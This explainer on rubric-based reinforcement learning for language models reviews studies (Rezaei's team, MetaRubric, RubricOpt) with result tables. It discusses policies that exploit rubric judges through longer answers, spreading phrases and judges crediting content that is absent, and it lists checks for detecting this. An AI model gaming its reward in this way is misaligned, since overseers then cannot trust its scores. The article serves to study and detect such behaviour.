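Rezaei's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with 15,528 human-written criteria. The rubric score in the table uses only human-written criteria, on prompts kept out of training.

| Training rubric | Rubric score | AlpacaEval (%) | Length controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
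|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, control is the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, control is the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The fixed human-written rubrics raise the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points but lower the length-controlled rate by 0.2 points, so nearly all of the gain is associated with longer answers. Criteria learned from preference pairs do better, but their length-controlled gains over the starting model are only 2.2 and 3.3 points, roughly a tenth of the uncontrolled gains. Length control may be too harsh here, since an answer often has to be longer to meet more criteria.

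Comparing pairs seems to help, although the rubric score doesn't show it. Criteria drawn from single responses produce almost the same rubric score as criteria drawn from pairs, even on new prompts, but a lower Arena-Hard score than the human-written rubrics alone.

A second experiment, with science and mathematics prompts and expert-written rubrics, shows the same problem. Adding criteria from single responses raised the rubric score from 39.2 to 40.9, but accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.6% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and from 79.9% to 78.3% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Adding criteria from pairs raised all three scores. The changes in accuracy are small, though. The drop on GPQA-Diamond is about five of its 198 questions.

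### Credit for content that isn't there

Even a complete rubric fails if the judge gives credit for something the response doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this "vacuous credit". In their example, a heart patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines vary, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

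To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. As a control, they had GPT-5.5 delete generic statements instead and keep the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
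| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The judges usually still gave credit after GPT-5.5 deleted the required content. Some of that credit might be deserved if the deletions were incomplete, but this is unlikely to explain rates this high.

Such mistakes can reverse the direction of training. If the judge wrongly decides that the risotto recipe fits a vegetarian diet, the recipe's reward rises from 0.47 to 1.0. That is higher than the curry's 0.82, so GRPO would make the risotto more likely.

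Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. The training reward rose, but three stronger judges gave the policy lower scores on separate test queries as training went on. A criterion counted as met only if all three said it was. This rule would lower the scores throughout training, but it wouldn't by itself make them decline.

MetaRubric gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest:

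credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction measures whether the response meets the requirement, coverage measures whether it includes the required information, and support measures whether the evidence backs it. Suppose the criterion requires a cooking time, but the recipe only has the phrase "fit easily into your evening". A lenient judge might give it 0.9 for satisfaction, but a coverage score of 0 would still make its overall score 0.

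The method also pairs each prompt with a version that changes one important fact, such as the patient's age, so that generic advice is less likely to satisfy both rubrics. In the open-ended tasks, a small model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, and correct answers add to the reward.

After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a revision only if the new wording improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and preserves the original requirement.

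The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with the best of three other training algorithms. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, and HealthBench-Hard is the difficult part of HealthBench.

| Model and test | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.40 | 76.60 | 78.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.00 | 76.60 | 76.80 |
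| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.60 | 70.80 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric gains 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO on PubMedQA, but at most 1.8 points over the best alternative. For Qwen3-8B, the lead is one question out of 500. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once and used only medical tasks, so differences this small may not repeat.

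Their ablations with the Qwen3-4B models suggest that adapting the rubric matters more than checking the evidence. Removing the evidence checks lowers the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.22 points, while freezing the criteria and weights lowers it by 3.17. The frozen version would score 9.85, slightly below ordinary GRPO, even though it keeps the evidence checks.

The improvement also doesn't carry over to a new training run. When Fan and Yoon retrained the starting model using only the final rubric, the model's HealthBench-Hard score rose from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the full method. They suggest that the late criteria suit the errors of a partly trained policy and are less useful at the start. If so, a rubric can lose its value when the policy changes, even if the queries stay the same.

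### Signs to watch

A rising training reward shows only that the policy is getting better at satisfying its judge. These signs suggest that it is exploiting the rubric:

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The reward rises, but independent ratings stay flat or fall | Save copies of the policy during training and score them on new queries with judges that played no part in training |
| Win rates rise much faster than length-controlled win rates | Track average response length alongside the reward |
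| The rubric score rises while factual or mathematical accuracy falls | Give each saved copy the same questions with known answers |
| Credit survives after the required content is gone | Delete that content from a sample of responses, and delete irrelevant sentences as a control |
| One phrase spreads through unrelated responses | Count common openings and closings, then read some of the responses |

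The independent judges should come from different model families, because related models may share the training judge's mistakes. People should also rate a sample, since any judge model can be misled. For the deletion check, 100 responses are enough to find a serious problem. If the judge still credits 80% of them, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

### Revising the rubric between training rounds

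A developer who finds a fault can edit the rubric and train for another round. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the policy propose the edits itself. It trains the policy with DPO and adds the rubric to the prompt for both responses in a pair, rather than using it to judge responses. The pairs and labels stay the same. Every pair includes the rubric during the first tenth of training. The share of pairs that include it then falls smoothly to zero, and the last tenth of training uses no rubric. The tests also omit the rubric, to measure what the policy has learned.

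The rubric describes what to prefer and avoid on eight factors, such as sound reasoning, completeness and factual grounding. Between rounds, the policy reviews its own test failures for patterns and proposes an edit only if the rubric doesn't already cover a recurring failure. A program then checks the edit's size, the evidence it cites and whether it still addresses the right factor.

The text of the rubric affects training. Over 7,253 preference pairs, the training gradients with and without the rubric had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.79, which is an angle of about 40 degrees. This difference doesn't show that the rubric improves the policy. Chen and colleagues report gains over ordinary DPO for some combinations of model and dataset and losses for others.

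To isolate the effect of an edit, they continued training the same policy with the old rubric and with the revised one. The edit had mixed effects, even though the feedback that prompted it came partly from questions in the final evaluation, which should have given the revised rubric an advantage. The results are therefore weak support for automatic revision. A fairer test would collect the failures from one set of queries and evaluate the edit on another.
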